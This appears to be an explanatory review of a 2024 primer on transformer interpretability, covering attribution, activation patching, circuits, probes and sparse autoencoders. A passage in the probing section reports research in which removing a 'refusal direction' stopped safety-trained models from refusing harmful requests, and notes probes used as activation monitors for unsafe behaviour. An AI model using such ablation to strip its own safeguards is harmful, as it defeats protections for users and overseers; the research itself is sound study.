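# Ferrando et al.'s "A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models" as an introduction to interpretability

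## What is the primer, and how does it describe a transformer?

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), by Javier Ferrando, Gabriele Sarti, Arianna Bisazza and Marta R. Costa-jussà, is a technical survey of interpretability, the research that tries to find out how the numbers inside a model produce a particular answer. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, and most current ones are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. Engineers train these networks on data instead of programming them line by line, so even the people who build a model do not know how it arrives at a particular answer.

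The four authors worked at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, the University of Groningen and FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. They posted the primer as a preprint on 30 April 2024 and released the third and latest version on 13 October 2024. It has apparently not passed peer review. In February 2026, the *Javier Ferrando* page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, listed it only as a preprint, although it listed conference versions of several of Ferrando's other 2024 papers. Peer review matters less for a survey than for a new experiment, but without it small errors are left for readers to catch, including one discussed below.

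Ferrando and colleagues describe their text as a "concise, in-depth technical introduction". They write for readers who are comfortable with vectors and matrices, and they use one notation for work originally published in many different notations. The notation varied partly because two groups of researchers had been studying the same models with little contact between them.

### Two research traditions

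The older group belongs to natural language processing (NLP), the academic study of how computers handle human language. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the field's interpretability work to 2016, when researchers were looking for linguistic structure in the networks that preceded transformers. A dedicated workshop, BlackboxNLP, followed in 2018, and the field's main conference opened an interpretability track in 2020. Much of the work was on BERT, an encoder model, meaning that each word's vector can draw on the words both before and after it. Rogers's *A Primer in BERTology* surveyed more than 150 studies of BERT. Typical tools were probes (small classifiers trained to predict a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors) and attribution scores for the input words.

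Mechanistic interpretability began with image models. Chris Olah coined the term, which first appeared publicly in 2020 in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of a network's internal steps from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an output. Several of the researchers moved to Anthropic and turned to GPT-style language models in 2021. In these decoder-only models, each position draws only on earlier text, and the model predicts what comes next. Many who joined the researchers came from outside NLP, drawn by the argument that AI poses an existential risk that better understanding could reduce. Until mid-2023, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount, the group shared most of its findings on blogs, forums and chat servers, and at invitation-only workshops. Some members opposed publication altogether because they feared it would speed up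 dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this group existed.

When the newcomers did start to publish at conferences, NLP researchers complained, with some justification, that they were reinventing known methods. Activation patching, for example, means replacing an internal value with one from another run and measuring the change in output. A popular 2022 guide to the mechanistic field credited it to a paper of that year, though two NLP groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020. But the newcomers also found new things. Earlier studies had described attention heads (explained below) one at a time. The work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads together continue a repeated pattern, so that a model given "ABABA" predicts "B". Saphra and Wiegreffe, whose earlier papers belong to the NLP tradition, also credit the mechanistic community with making interpretability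 popular. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later survey, reports that the mechanistic side answered its critics by arguing that detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight into a model's behaviour.

The word "mechanistic" has become hard to define. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses, from a strict one that requires evidence of cause and effect inside the network to a loose one that covers all interpretability research. A newcomer who sees the term in a paper's title therefore learns little about the paper's method.

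By early 2024 the two groups were converging. About six weeks before the primer came out, Mohebbi, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) gave a conference tutorial, *Transformer-specific Interpretability*. They told NLP researchers to move beyond general-purpose methods, which often disagreed with one another, and taught circuit analysis alongside NLP's own techniques. Ferrando's career has followed a similar path, from doctoral research in Barcelona, with internships at Meta, Apple and Amazon, to MATS, a programme that brings new researchers into AI safety. Ferrando worked there under Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability. The primer covers methods from both traditions and applies them to decoder-only models, which the earlier NLP surveys had mostly left out.

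### The plan of the text

Section 2 of the primer describes the parts of a transformer. Sections 3 and 4 cover the methods, which Ferrando and colleagues divide by purpose. Suppose a model has completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris". Researchers who want to *localise* the behaviour look for the input words or parts of the network that were responsible for the answer (section 3). Those who want to *decode* try to work out what information an internal vector contains, such as the one at the word "is" (section 4). A study often needs both, since finding the part that matters does not explain what it computes. Section 5 catalogues mechanisms that researchers had found in language models by 2024, and section 6 is a short guide to software.

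### Tokens and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The embedding matrix W_E has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This row is the token's embedding, the vector the computation starts with.

Each position in the text has its own vector of d numbers. In every layer an attention block adds a vector to it, and then a feed-forward block adds another:

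after attention = before + attention output

after the layer = after attention + feed-forward output

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Ferrando and colleagues take the idea from Anthropic's 2021 paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. This description doesn't change the model's arithmetic, but it emphasizes the additions, which most of the later methods depend on.

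### Attention heads

Attention is the only operation that moves information from one position to another. Each attention block contains several heads working in parallel. The primer splits each head's work into two parts.

The query-key part determines where the head looks. For the current position i and each position j up to and including it, the head computes a score

xᵢ W_QK xⱼᵀ / √d_k

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual stream vectors at the two positions, W_QK is a learned matrix and d_k is the length of the head's internal vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights aᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The output-value part determines what the head copies. It multiplies each xⱼ by a second learned matrix, W_OV, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

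head output = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_OV

In the example about France, the query-key part of a head at "is" could put most of the weight on "France", and its output-value part could turn the vector for "France" into one that favours "Paris". Either part can fail without the other, which is a practical reason to analyse them separately.

Ordinary transformer code arranges this calculation differently. It multiplies each xⱼ by a value matrix W_V, joins the results from all the heads end to end, and multiplies the long vector by one large output matrix. The result is the same because the large matrix can be cut into horizontal blocks W_O, one per head, and multiplying the joined vector by the whole matrix is equivalent to multiplying each head's piece by its own block and adding the products. Each head's W_OV is its W_V times its block W_O. Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii (2024) point out in *Formulation*, a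 set of course notes that adopts the primer's notation, that W_QK and W_OV are d by d matrices but have low rank, because each is the product of two thin ones. A single head can therefore use only a small part of the information in the residual stream, and can write to only a small part of it.

### Feed-forward blocks as memories

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix W_in, applies a simple non-linear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W_out. The outputs of g are the activations of the block's neurons, and there are often four times as many neurons as entries in the residual stream vector.

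Ferrando and colleagues explain this with a comparison from a 2021 paper by Mor Geva and colleagues, who likened the block to a memory of keys and values. Each column of W_in is a key. The more closely the incoming vector matches the key, the larger (roughly) the neuron's activation. Each row of W_out is a value, and the activation sets how much of that value goes into the output:

feed-forward output = Σᵤ nᵤ × valueᵤ, where nᵤ = g(x · keyᵤ)

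It is a loose sort of memory, because thousands of keys may match a little and the output blends all their values, whereas a dictionary returns one entry for one key.

The function g also explains why researchers study single neurons. Without it, one could rotate the middle vector by any amount, undo the rotation in W_out, and have the same network with different neurons. Because g acts on each number separately, it rules this out. This makes individual neurons more likely to mean something, though many respond to several unrelated things.

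### The prediction as a sum

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix W_U. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Since every block only ever added to the residual stream, the final vector is the original embedding plus the output of every head and every feed-forward block at that position. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over addition, which gives the primer's equation 10:

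logits = embedding × W_U + Σ (head output × W_U) + Σ (feed-forward output × W_U)

For a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, this sum has 157 terms, each a list of logits: one from each of the 144 heads, one from each of the 12 feed-forward blocks, and one from the embedding.

A toy model with one head, one feed-forward block and d = 2 shows how the accounting works. Its vocabulary is "Paris", "Rome" and "the", and the columns of W_U for those tokens are (1, 2), (2, 0) and (0, 1).

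| Component | Output | Paris | Rome | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention head | (0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Feed-forward block | (−1, 1) | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Total | (0, 3) | 6 | 0 | 3 |

The embedding alone favours "Rome". The head contributes most of the score for "Paris", and the feed-forward block cancels the score for "Rome". After softmax, "Paris" has a probability of about 95%. Direct logit attribution, a method in section 3 of the primer, means reading off such a table for a real model.

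The terms are less separate than the table makes them look, because later components work on what earlier ones wrote. The primer shows this with a model of two attention layers, each reduced to a single matrix, W₁ and W₂. The first layer turns x into x + xW₁. The second adds that whole vector times W₂, so the final vector is

x + xW₁ + xW₂ + xW₁W₂

The last term, which researchers call a virtual attention head, is the joint product of both layers, but Equation 10 includes all of it in the second layer's contribution.

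### A slip in the matrix shapes

In the primer's main text, W_E has one row per vocabulary token and d columns, and W_U has d rows and one column per token. The notation table in appendix A appears to swap these shapes. The main text is right. In the toy model, W_U has two rows and three columns, so a vector of two numbers can multiply it from the left, which would be impossible with the shapes swapped.

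The swapped shapes probably come from a difference in convention. The primer writes vectors as rows and puts matrices on their right. Loftus and colleagues warn that this confuses mathematicians, who usually write vectors as columns and put matrices on the left. Under the column convention, those shapes would be correct. The course notes have the same inconsistency, since their list of notation follows the primer's main text but one of their discussion questions gives the embedding matrix as d by vocabulary size. Version 3 of the primer also corrects an index in equation 1 that ran one token too far in older copies.

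### Layer normalisation

Equation 10 leaves out normalisation, which a transformer applies to the vector before each block and normally before the unembedding too. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned number and adds a learned constant. All of these steps except the division are matrix multiplications or additions, which would preserve the sum. The division is a problem because the standard deviation depends on all the components together.

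The primer handles this in appendix B by treating the standard deviation as a constant, fixed at its value in the run under study. Normalisation then becomes one matrix multiplication plus a constant. Appendix C shows how to fold the normalisation's learned weights into the next matrix in the network, so that they don't have to be analysed separately. Each component still makes its own contribution to the logits, now divided by a number that is the same for every component.

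This accounting is correct for a single run, but it does not predict what would happen if a component were missing. Some models, including Llama 2, use a simpler normalisation that skips the mean and divides by the root mean square of the entries. In the toy model, ignoring the learned weights, this turns the total (0, 3) into roughly (0, 1.41), and the head still accounts for two thirds of the "Paris" logit. If we delete the head and hold the other two outputs fixed, the total is (0, 1), which also normalises to roughly (0, 1.41), so the prediction does not change. Real cases are seldom so extreme, but the accounting can still overstate the effect of removing a component.

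*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short critical note, takes the objection further. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream in a middle layer, every later block receives a different input and responds non-linearly, so the additive structure gives no guarantee about the result. The note also points out that one can write the final vector of a network without residual connections as a sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of zero on all but the last. That is true, but such a sum has only one non-zero term, so there is nothing to divide among the components. In a transformer, the division into 157 parts does give information about the run, but a researcher has to intervene on the model to establish whether a part with a large share caused the prediction.

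## How does it explain which parts of a model produce a prediction?

Section 3 of the primer first covers methods that score the words of the prompt for their influence on a prediction, which NLP researchers had long used. It then covers later work by mechanistic researchers, who scored attention heads and feed-forward blocks. The calculations are often closely related, and the primer's shared notation makes the similarities easy to see.

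### Scoring the input words

Input attribution gives each token in the prompt a score for its contribution to the prediction. One family of methods uses gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to a token's embedding measures how fast the logit would change if the embedding moved slightly. Its length gives one number per token, but that number only measures sensitivity. To estimate a contribution, researchers often multiply the gradient by the embedding itself, a method known as gradient × input:

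score of token i = ∇ᵢf_w · xᵢ

Here f_w is the model's score for the predicted token w, xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and ∇ᵢf_w is the gradient with respect to that embedding.

A gradient only measures the effect of small changes. If the model is almost certain of "Paris", a slight change to "France" may barely move the probability, so the gradient is close to zero even though the answer depends on that word. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, reduces this problem. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input, such as all zeros, to the real input, and multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs.

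Another family of methods removes a token and measures how far the score for w falls. This needs no calculus, but it takes a separate run for every token. Removing a token also makes the prompt unlike the text the model learned from, so the model may behave oddly for reasons that have little to do with the missing token. SHAP, a well-known method of this kind, uses ideas from game theory to divide the credit among the inputs.

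Attention weights are an alternative that requires no extra computation, but they are a poor guide on their own because a large weight on a very short vector moves little information. Ferrando's earlier research helped develop scores that also take the weighted vectors into account.

In language models, all these scores also fail to separate words that favor one particular prediction from words that favor many similar ones. In "The capital of France is", the word "capital" raises the model's score for "Paris", but also for many other cities. In 2022, Yin and Neubig proposed a contrastive version that explains why the model predicted "Paris" rather than an alternative such as "Rome". It takes the gradient of f_w − f_o, where o is the alternative. "Capital" should then lose most of its attribution score because it supports both cities, while "France" should keep its own.

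The primer is frank about how often input attribution fails. Popular methods disagree with one another, and some give much the same scores after researchers change the model. The most serious objection is a proof by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. It covers methods with two properties that sound desirable:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the real input and its average output for the baseline.
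- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, such scores are no better than random guessing at predicting how altering a feature changes the output.

For example, suppose a model has one input feature, and its output is 0 at the baseline input of 0 and 1 at the real input of 1. Completeness forces the feature's score to be 1, whether the output is rising or falling steeply at the real input.

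The proof assumes that the models can represent enough piecewise linear functions, as neural networks of reasonable size can. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that the scores are misleading for every trained model. However, Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets of tables and images. The plain gradient does better for very small changes to the input because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times on altered inputs.

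Correlated features are another obstacle. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Its examples include decision-tree models but no language models. Still, the words in a sentence are also correlated, which is a reason not to read much into the exact order of token scores.

### Direct logit attribution

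Gradient × input also works on a model's components. Direct logit attribution multiplies each component's output by a token's column of the unembedding matrix. If we ignore normalisation, that column is the gradient of the token's logit with respect to the final vector, so this is gradient × input with the component's output in place of the embedding.

Suppose the vector at the last position is the sum of four outputs. The "Paris" logit is the vector's first coordinate, and the "Rome" logit is its second.

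| Component | Output | Paris | Rome | Paris minus Rome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Head A | (2, 0) | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| Head B | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Feed-forward block | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | (3, 2.5) | 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 |

The feed-forward block raises both logits equally, so it favours neither city, even though it is the second-largest contributor to the "Paris" logit. Head B adds little to the "Paris" logit but almost cancels head A's effect on the difference between the two logits. That difference, shown in the last column, is the mechanistic counterpart of contrastive attribution. It is usually more useful than the "Paris" column because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

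Researchers can divide the contributions further, by single neuron or by how much of a head's output came from each earlier position. For head A, dividing by position could show that nearly all of the +2 came from the position of "France".

Direct logit attribution misses indirect effects. For example, an early head might find the word "France" and pass its location to a later head, which then writes the answer. The prediction depends on the early head, even though that head adds nothing directly to the "Paris" logit. To detect its effect, researchers have to change its output and see how the prediction changes.

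### Activation patching

Activation patching is the internal counterpart of removing a word. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save the output of each component.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the logits.
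3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's output with the saved value from the clean run.

The result is a recovery score:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the "Paris" logit minus the "Rome" logit in that run. If the difference is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the patch recovers (2 + 1) / (3 + 1), or 75%. Researchers then repeat the third run for every component they want to test. The method is still in use: *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, teaches it with the same two landmarks.

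Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run and tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run and tests whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two tests can identify different components. Suppose a component C works only if it receives the right signal from both A and B. Denoising A alone has no effect, because B is still corrupted, while noising either one breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of the two signals, denoising either one restores the behaviour, and noising either one has no effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss components that matter. The primer defines both directions but leaves this point to Heimersheim and Nanda's guide, which a newcomer would benefit from reading before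 running experiments.

The replacement value also matters. It can be zero, or it can come from another prompt, an average over many prompts, or a run with random noise added to the embeddings. Zeros and noise can push the model into states it never reaches on ordinary text. When Zhang and Nanda tested GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, adding noise produced a sharp peak of importance around layer 16 of the feed-forward blocks, but the peak was two to five times lower when they swapped words in the prompt instead. They recommend swapping words, though they don't dismiss the results from noise.

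Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation locates the components that track the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates those that process the landmark. They also prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the initial probability.

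### From components to connections

Patching a head changes the input of every later component, so the result doesn't show which of them passed the effect on. Path patching helps identify them by using the fact that each component's input is a sum of earlier outputs. A researcher can replace one of those outputs in a single component's input without replacing it in the others. In a one-layer model, for instance, this separates a head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through the feed-forward block.

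A large model has far too many connections to patch one by one. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with a gradient:

estimated effect = (corrupted value − clean value) · gradient of the logit difference

The gradient comes from the clean run. The calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, regardless of the number of connections. It has the same form as the old NLP method, but is applied to a connection inside the network instead of a word, with the corrupted prompt as the baseline.

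In the toy model above, if the corrupted prompt changes head A's output from (2, 0) to (0, 2), the change is (−2, 2). The gradient is (1, −1), so the estimated effect on the logit difference is −4. The estimate is exact here because the path to the logits is linear, but it can be far off if the path runs through a non-linear block.

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) compared these estimates with the true patching effects. On a task about Python documentation, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large as they should have been. The method still recovered known circuits better than ACDC, an algorithm that removes connections one at a time by real patching, on two of three tasks. Such rough estimates are probably good enough because finding a circuit only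 requires separating the important connections from the rest. However, the known circuits were identified by earlier researchers, who may have missed parts.

### Induction heads

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, show why connections between heads matter. For example, a text might mention "Aunt Sally" and later repeat "Aunt". In an early layer, a previous token head copies information about the preceding word, "Aunt", into the residual stream at "Sally". In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Aunt" uses this information to attend to "Sally" and raises the logit of "Sally".

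Direct logit attribution would identify the induction head but miss the previous token head it depends on. Path patching can find the previous token head, because corrupting its connection to the part of the induction head that matches positions spoils the prediction. Researchers also test such heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model can't rely on what it has learned about real names.

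### The indirect object circuit

The best-known circuit in the primer comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 Small, a model with 144 attention heads, completes prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. On average, the model gives the correct name a logit 3.56 higher than the other name, and it prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time.

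Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, at each step patching paths with values from sentences containing three unrelated names. Three *name mover heads*, which attend to a name and copy it, had the largest positive direct effect on the answer. Four *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for subject) steer the name movers away from "John". The S-inhibition heads rely on duplicate token heads and induction heads, which detect that "John" has appeared twice. Induction heads usually continue a pattern, but here they signal a repetition and its position.

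The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To measure its faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all other heads with averages. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

The score doesn't establish that the circuit is complete, because a smaller circuit that omitted two of the seven classes of heads came within 0.1 of the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the whole model and checking whether the two still behaved alike. They did for random sets of heads, but a targeted search found sets for which the logit differences diverged by as much as 3.09. The primer describes the mechanism clearly but mentions neither the 87% score nor the failed test, so a newcomer could easily think the circuit is more complete than it is.

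The explanation did lead to a useful prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% without that sentence. An extra sentence about John had no such effect.

### Three limitations and the replies

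Ferrando and colleagues list three limitations of circuit analysis:

1. Researchers have to design prompt templates and matching corrupted prompts for each task.
2. Picking out a circuit from the importance scores takes human inspection and expertise.
3. An intervention can change how later components behave, so its effect is hard to interpret.

Self-repair is the clearest case of the third problem. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues suspect this is caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. Copy suppression heads offer another explanation. They reduce the score of a name that the model is already about to predict, so removing the head that promotes the name leaves them less to suppress. The repair is usually partial. Heimersheim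 and Nanda cite a study in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an important component would appear to have only about 30% of its real influence.

The methods in the primer address these problems to different degrees. ACDC automates the search for a circuit, but it needs a run of the model for every patch. Edge attribution patching takes much less compute, and a later version, EAP-IG, improves its estimates by adding the averaging step from integrated gradients. Of these methods, only information flow routes, which Ferrando developed with Voita, needs no corrupted prompts or interventions. It uses a single run of the model and keeps a connection if one component's output closely resembles the vector that the next component receives.

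### A benchmark for circuit methods

No large common test for these methods existed when the primer came out. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced one in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its four tasks cover indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The researchers ran them on four language models, the largest being Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and trained a fifth model to contain a known circuit.

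Each method ranks the connections in a model. The benchmark then keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, replaces the rest with values from a corrupted prompt, and calculates how much of the logit difference the kept connections recover. The main score is the average distance from full recovery over all these sizes, so 0 is best.

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 Small | Indirect objects, Qwen-2.5 | Indirect objects, Llama-3.1 | Easy science, Llama-3.1 |
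|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | too slow | too slow |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.64 |

EAP-IG was the best method overall, which supports the primer's view that gradients are a good substitute for patching. Surprisingly, exact patching did badly on Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is because they could run it on only a few examples, and because testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together.

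The information flow routes method did much worse, and no better than chance on some tasks. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the benchmark scores circuits using the kind of intervention the method was designed to avoid. But a circuit that is supposed to show what causes a prediction should pass such a test, so these results are a reason for caution about this last reply to the three limitations.

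The benchmark's second track tests methods for locating a single concept, such as the carried 1 in 17 + 25. If a researcher replaces only that information with the "no carry" from 30 + 47, the model's answer should change from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which the primer describes as patching one learned direction or subspace of a vector, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector's ordinary entries.

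### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which Anthropic published in March 2025, describes a method that works with much smaller units than heads and blocks. The method uses a trained substitute for a model's feed-forward blocks, built from millions of features, of which only about a hundred are active at each token. Many of the features correspond to ideas people can name. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph of how the active features influence one another and the answer.

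To calculate the influences, the researchers fix the attention weights and the normalisation constant at their values for that prompt. The primer treats normalisation the same way. Everything between the features is then linear, and each connection's strength is a feature's activation multiplied by a gradient, which is gradient × input again. They then prune the graph, which typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

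Other researchers soon took up the method. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software for models with public weights. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the results.

Ameisen and colleagues report that in an 18-layer test model, their largest substitute predicted the same next token as the original for only 50% of test prompts, in a set that excluded the easiest ones. For each graph, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these "error nodes". The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when a feature's absence explains the answer. And the substitute may produce the same output as the original model through a different mechanism. To check this, the researchers change features in the original model and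 compare the effects with what the graph predicts. The match is reasonable one layer later and gets much worse over many layers.

For a reader of the primer, the method's most important gap is that it can't explain why an attention head attended to particular tokens, because it holds attention weights constant. On the "Aunt Sally" example, the graph shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier. It omits the match with "Aunt", which researchers had already found in 2021 using the older methods. Ameisen and colleagues concede that this case might be seen as "a kind of regression".

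## How does it explain what a model's internal states contain?

Section 4 of the primer explains how researchers read a model's internal vectors, including how they look for the features used to build attribution graphs. A feature is usually a property of the input that a person can understand, such as "this sentence is positive" or "this text is in French", although Ferrando and colleagues note that the field has no agreed definition.

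### Probes

To find out whether a model's vectors contain information about sentiment, researchers run the model on sentences they have labelled positive or negative and save the residual stream vectors at one layer. They then train a small classifier, the probe, on those vectors, leaving the model itself unchanged:

probability of "positive" = sigmoid(x · u + b)

Here x is the saved vector, u is a learned direction, b is a learned constant, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts u and b until the probabilities match the labels, and researchers then measure accuracy on new sentences. In BERT, researchers using probes found parts of speech in earlier layers than coreference (which words refer to the same thing). Older, hand-built NLP systems worked in the same order.

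A probe's high accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, the vector for a word may encode the word's first letter even if no later layer uses that information.

A probe may also learn the task from its own training data, in which case its accuracy is little evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to check for this. Researchers give each word a random label that stays the same throughout the data, then train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe scores 95% on the real labels and 60% on the random ones, most of its success probably comes from the vectors. A score of 90% on the random labels would mean that the probe can memorise almost any set of labels.

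Control tasks don't settle whether the model uses the information. Concept erasure tests that by removing the part of the vector that lies along u (scaled to length 1):

x′ = x − (x · u) u

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then x · u = 2, and x′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with u is zero. The researchers let the model continue from x′ and check whether its predictions change. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information in 2023, the model became much worse at predicting text. In practice a property may lie along several directions, so the stronger methods remove enough that no linear classifier can detect it. A later layer could still use what is left in a non-linear way, so a lack of effect is harder to interpret than a change.

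Correlation is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring a model's activations for unsafe behaviour. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes a linear probe on one layer as the baseline method for this. Such a monitor has to predict the behaviour, whether or not the model uses the information the probe detects.

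### From reading to steering

A probe's direction can also serve as an intervention. Instead of erasing the sentiment, a researcher can reverse it:

x′ = x − αu

With α = 3, the vector (2, 1) becomes (0.2, −1.4), and its score along u falls from 2 to −1. In 2023, Tigges and colleagues did this with a sentiment direction in the residual stream, which made the model generate text with the opposite sentiment. Interventions in the middle layers were the most effective.

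Researchers can also find a direction without training a classifier, by subtracting the average vector for one group of inputs from the average for another. Arditi and colleagues (2024) did this with harmful and harmless instructions and found a "refusal direction". When they removed it from the output of every component, models with safety training stopped refusing harmful requests.

Both results support the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode features as directions, or small sets of directions, in their vector spaces. In an early example from 2013, subtracting the word embedding for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gave a vector close to "Paris".

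### Superposition

Probes and averages can only find properties that a researcher has thought to label. Researchers can also examine what individual neurons respond to, but most neurons are hard to interpret because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Ferrando and colleagues give two possible reasons. A feature's direction may run across many neurons instead of lining up with one. The model may also store more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

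Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart. If each direction has length 1, the dot product of any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a function that sets negative numbers to zero recovers the right answer. When the first two features are both active at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works best for features that are rarely active together. Elhage and colleagues found in 2022 that small artificial models use superposition when features are rare in the training data.

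### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the separate features without labels. It is a small network that rewrites a vector z as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, or dictionary. Leaving out some constants:

activations: h = ReLU(z W_enc)

reconstruction: ẑ = h W_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and there are more rows than z has entries. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

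loss = ‖z − ẑ‖² + α × (sum of the activations)

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features. Suppose z = (3, 4), the dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both have an activation of 3. The reconstruction is (3, 3), so the squared error is 1. With α = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (3 + 3) = 0.6, and the total loss is 1.6. If the dictionary also contained (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone could reconstruct z exactly with an activation of 5, and the loss would be 0.5. Training therefore favours directions that match patterns the model uses often.

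The penalty has a side effect called shrinkage. In the last example, lowering the activation from 5 to 4.95 adds 0.0025 to the error but saves 0.005 on the penalty, so the SAE learns to underestimate the strength of its features. The primer covers three variants that address this:

- *Gated SAEs* decide whether a feature is active separately from how strong it is.
- *TopK SAEs* keep only the k largest activations and drop the penalty.
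- *JumpReLU SAEs* learn a threshold for each feature. They set activations below it to zero and leave the rest unchanged, and the penalty depends on the number of active features instead of their size.

To work out what a feature represents, researchers look at the texts that activate it most and at the tokens whose logits it raises. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to errors in computer code, and changed the model's behaviour by setting the activations of particular features to fixed values.

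The primer also reports early evidence of problems with SAEs. Marks and colleagues (2024) found that SAE reconstruction errors accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the original vectors. Gurnee found that these errors changed next-token predictions much more than random noise did, so the missing part seems to contain information the model relies on.

A common quality measure, "loss recovered", can hide this damage. It compares the model's prediction loss after replacing the original vector with the SAE's output to the loss after replacing it with something much cruder, often all zeros. If the losses are 2 normally, 2.5 with the SAE and 12 with zeros, the SAE recovers 95%, even though a rise from 2 to 2.5 can mean a much worse language model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually reduced a model to the level of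 one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Nanda replied that such conversions are difficult to do well, but agreed with the general point. The primer presents loss recovered as a standard measure without this caution.

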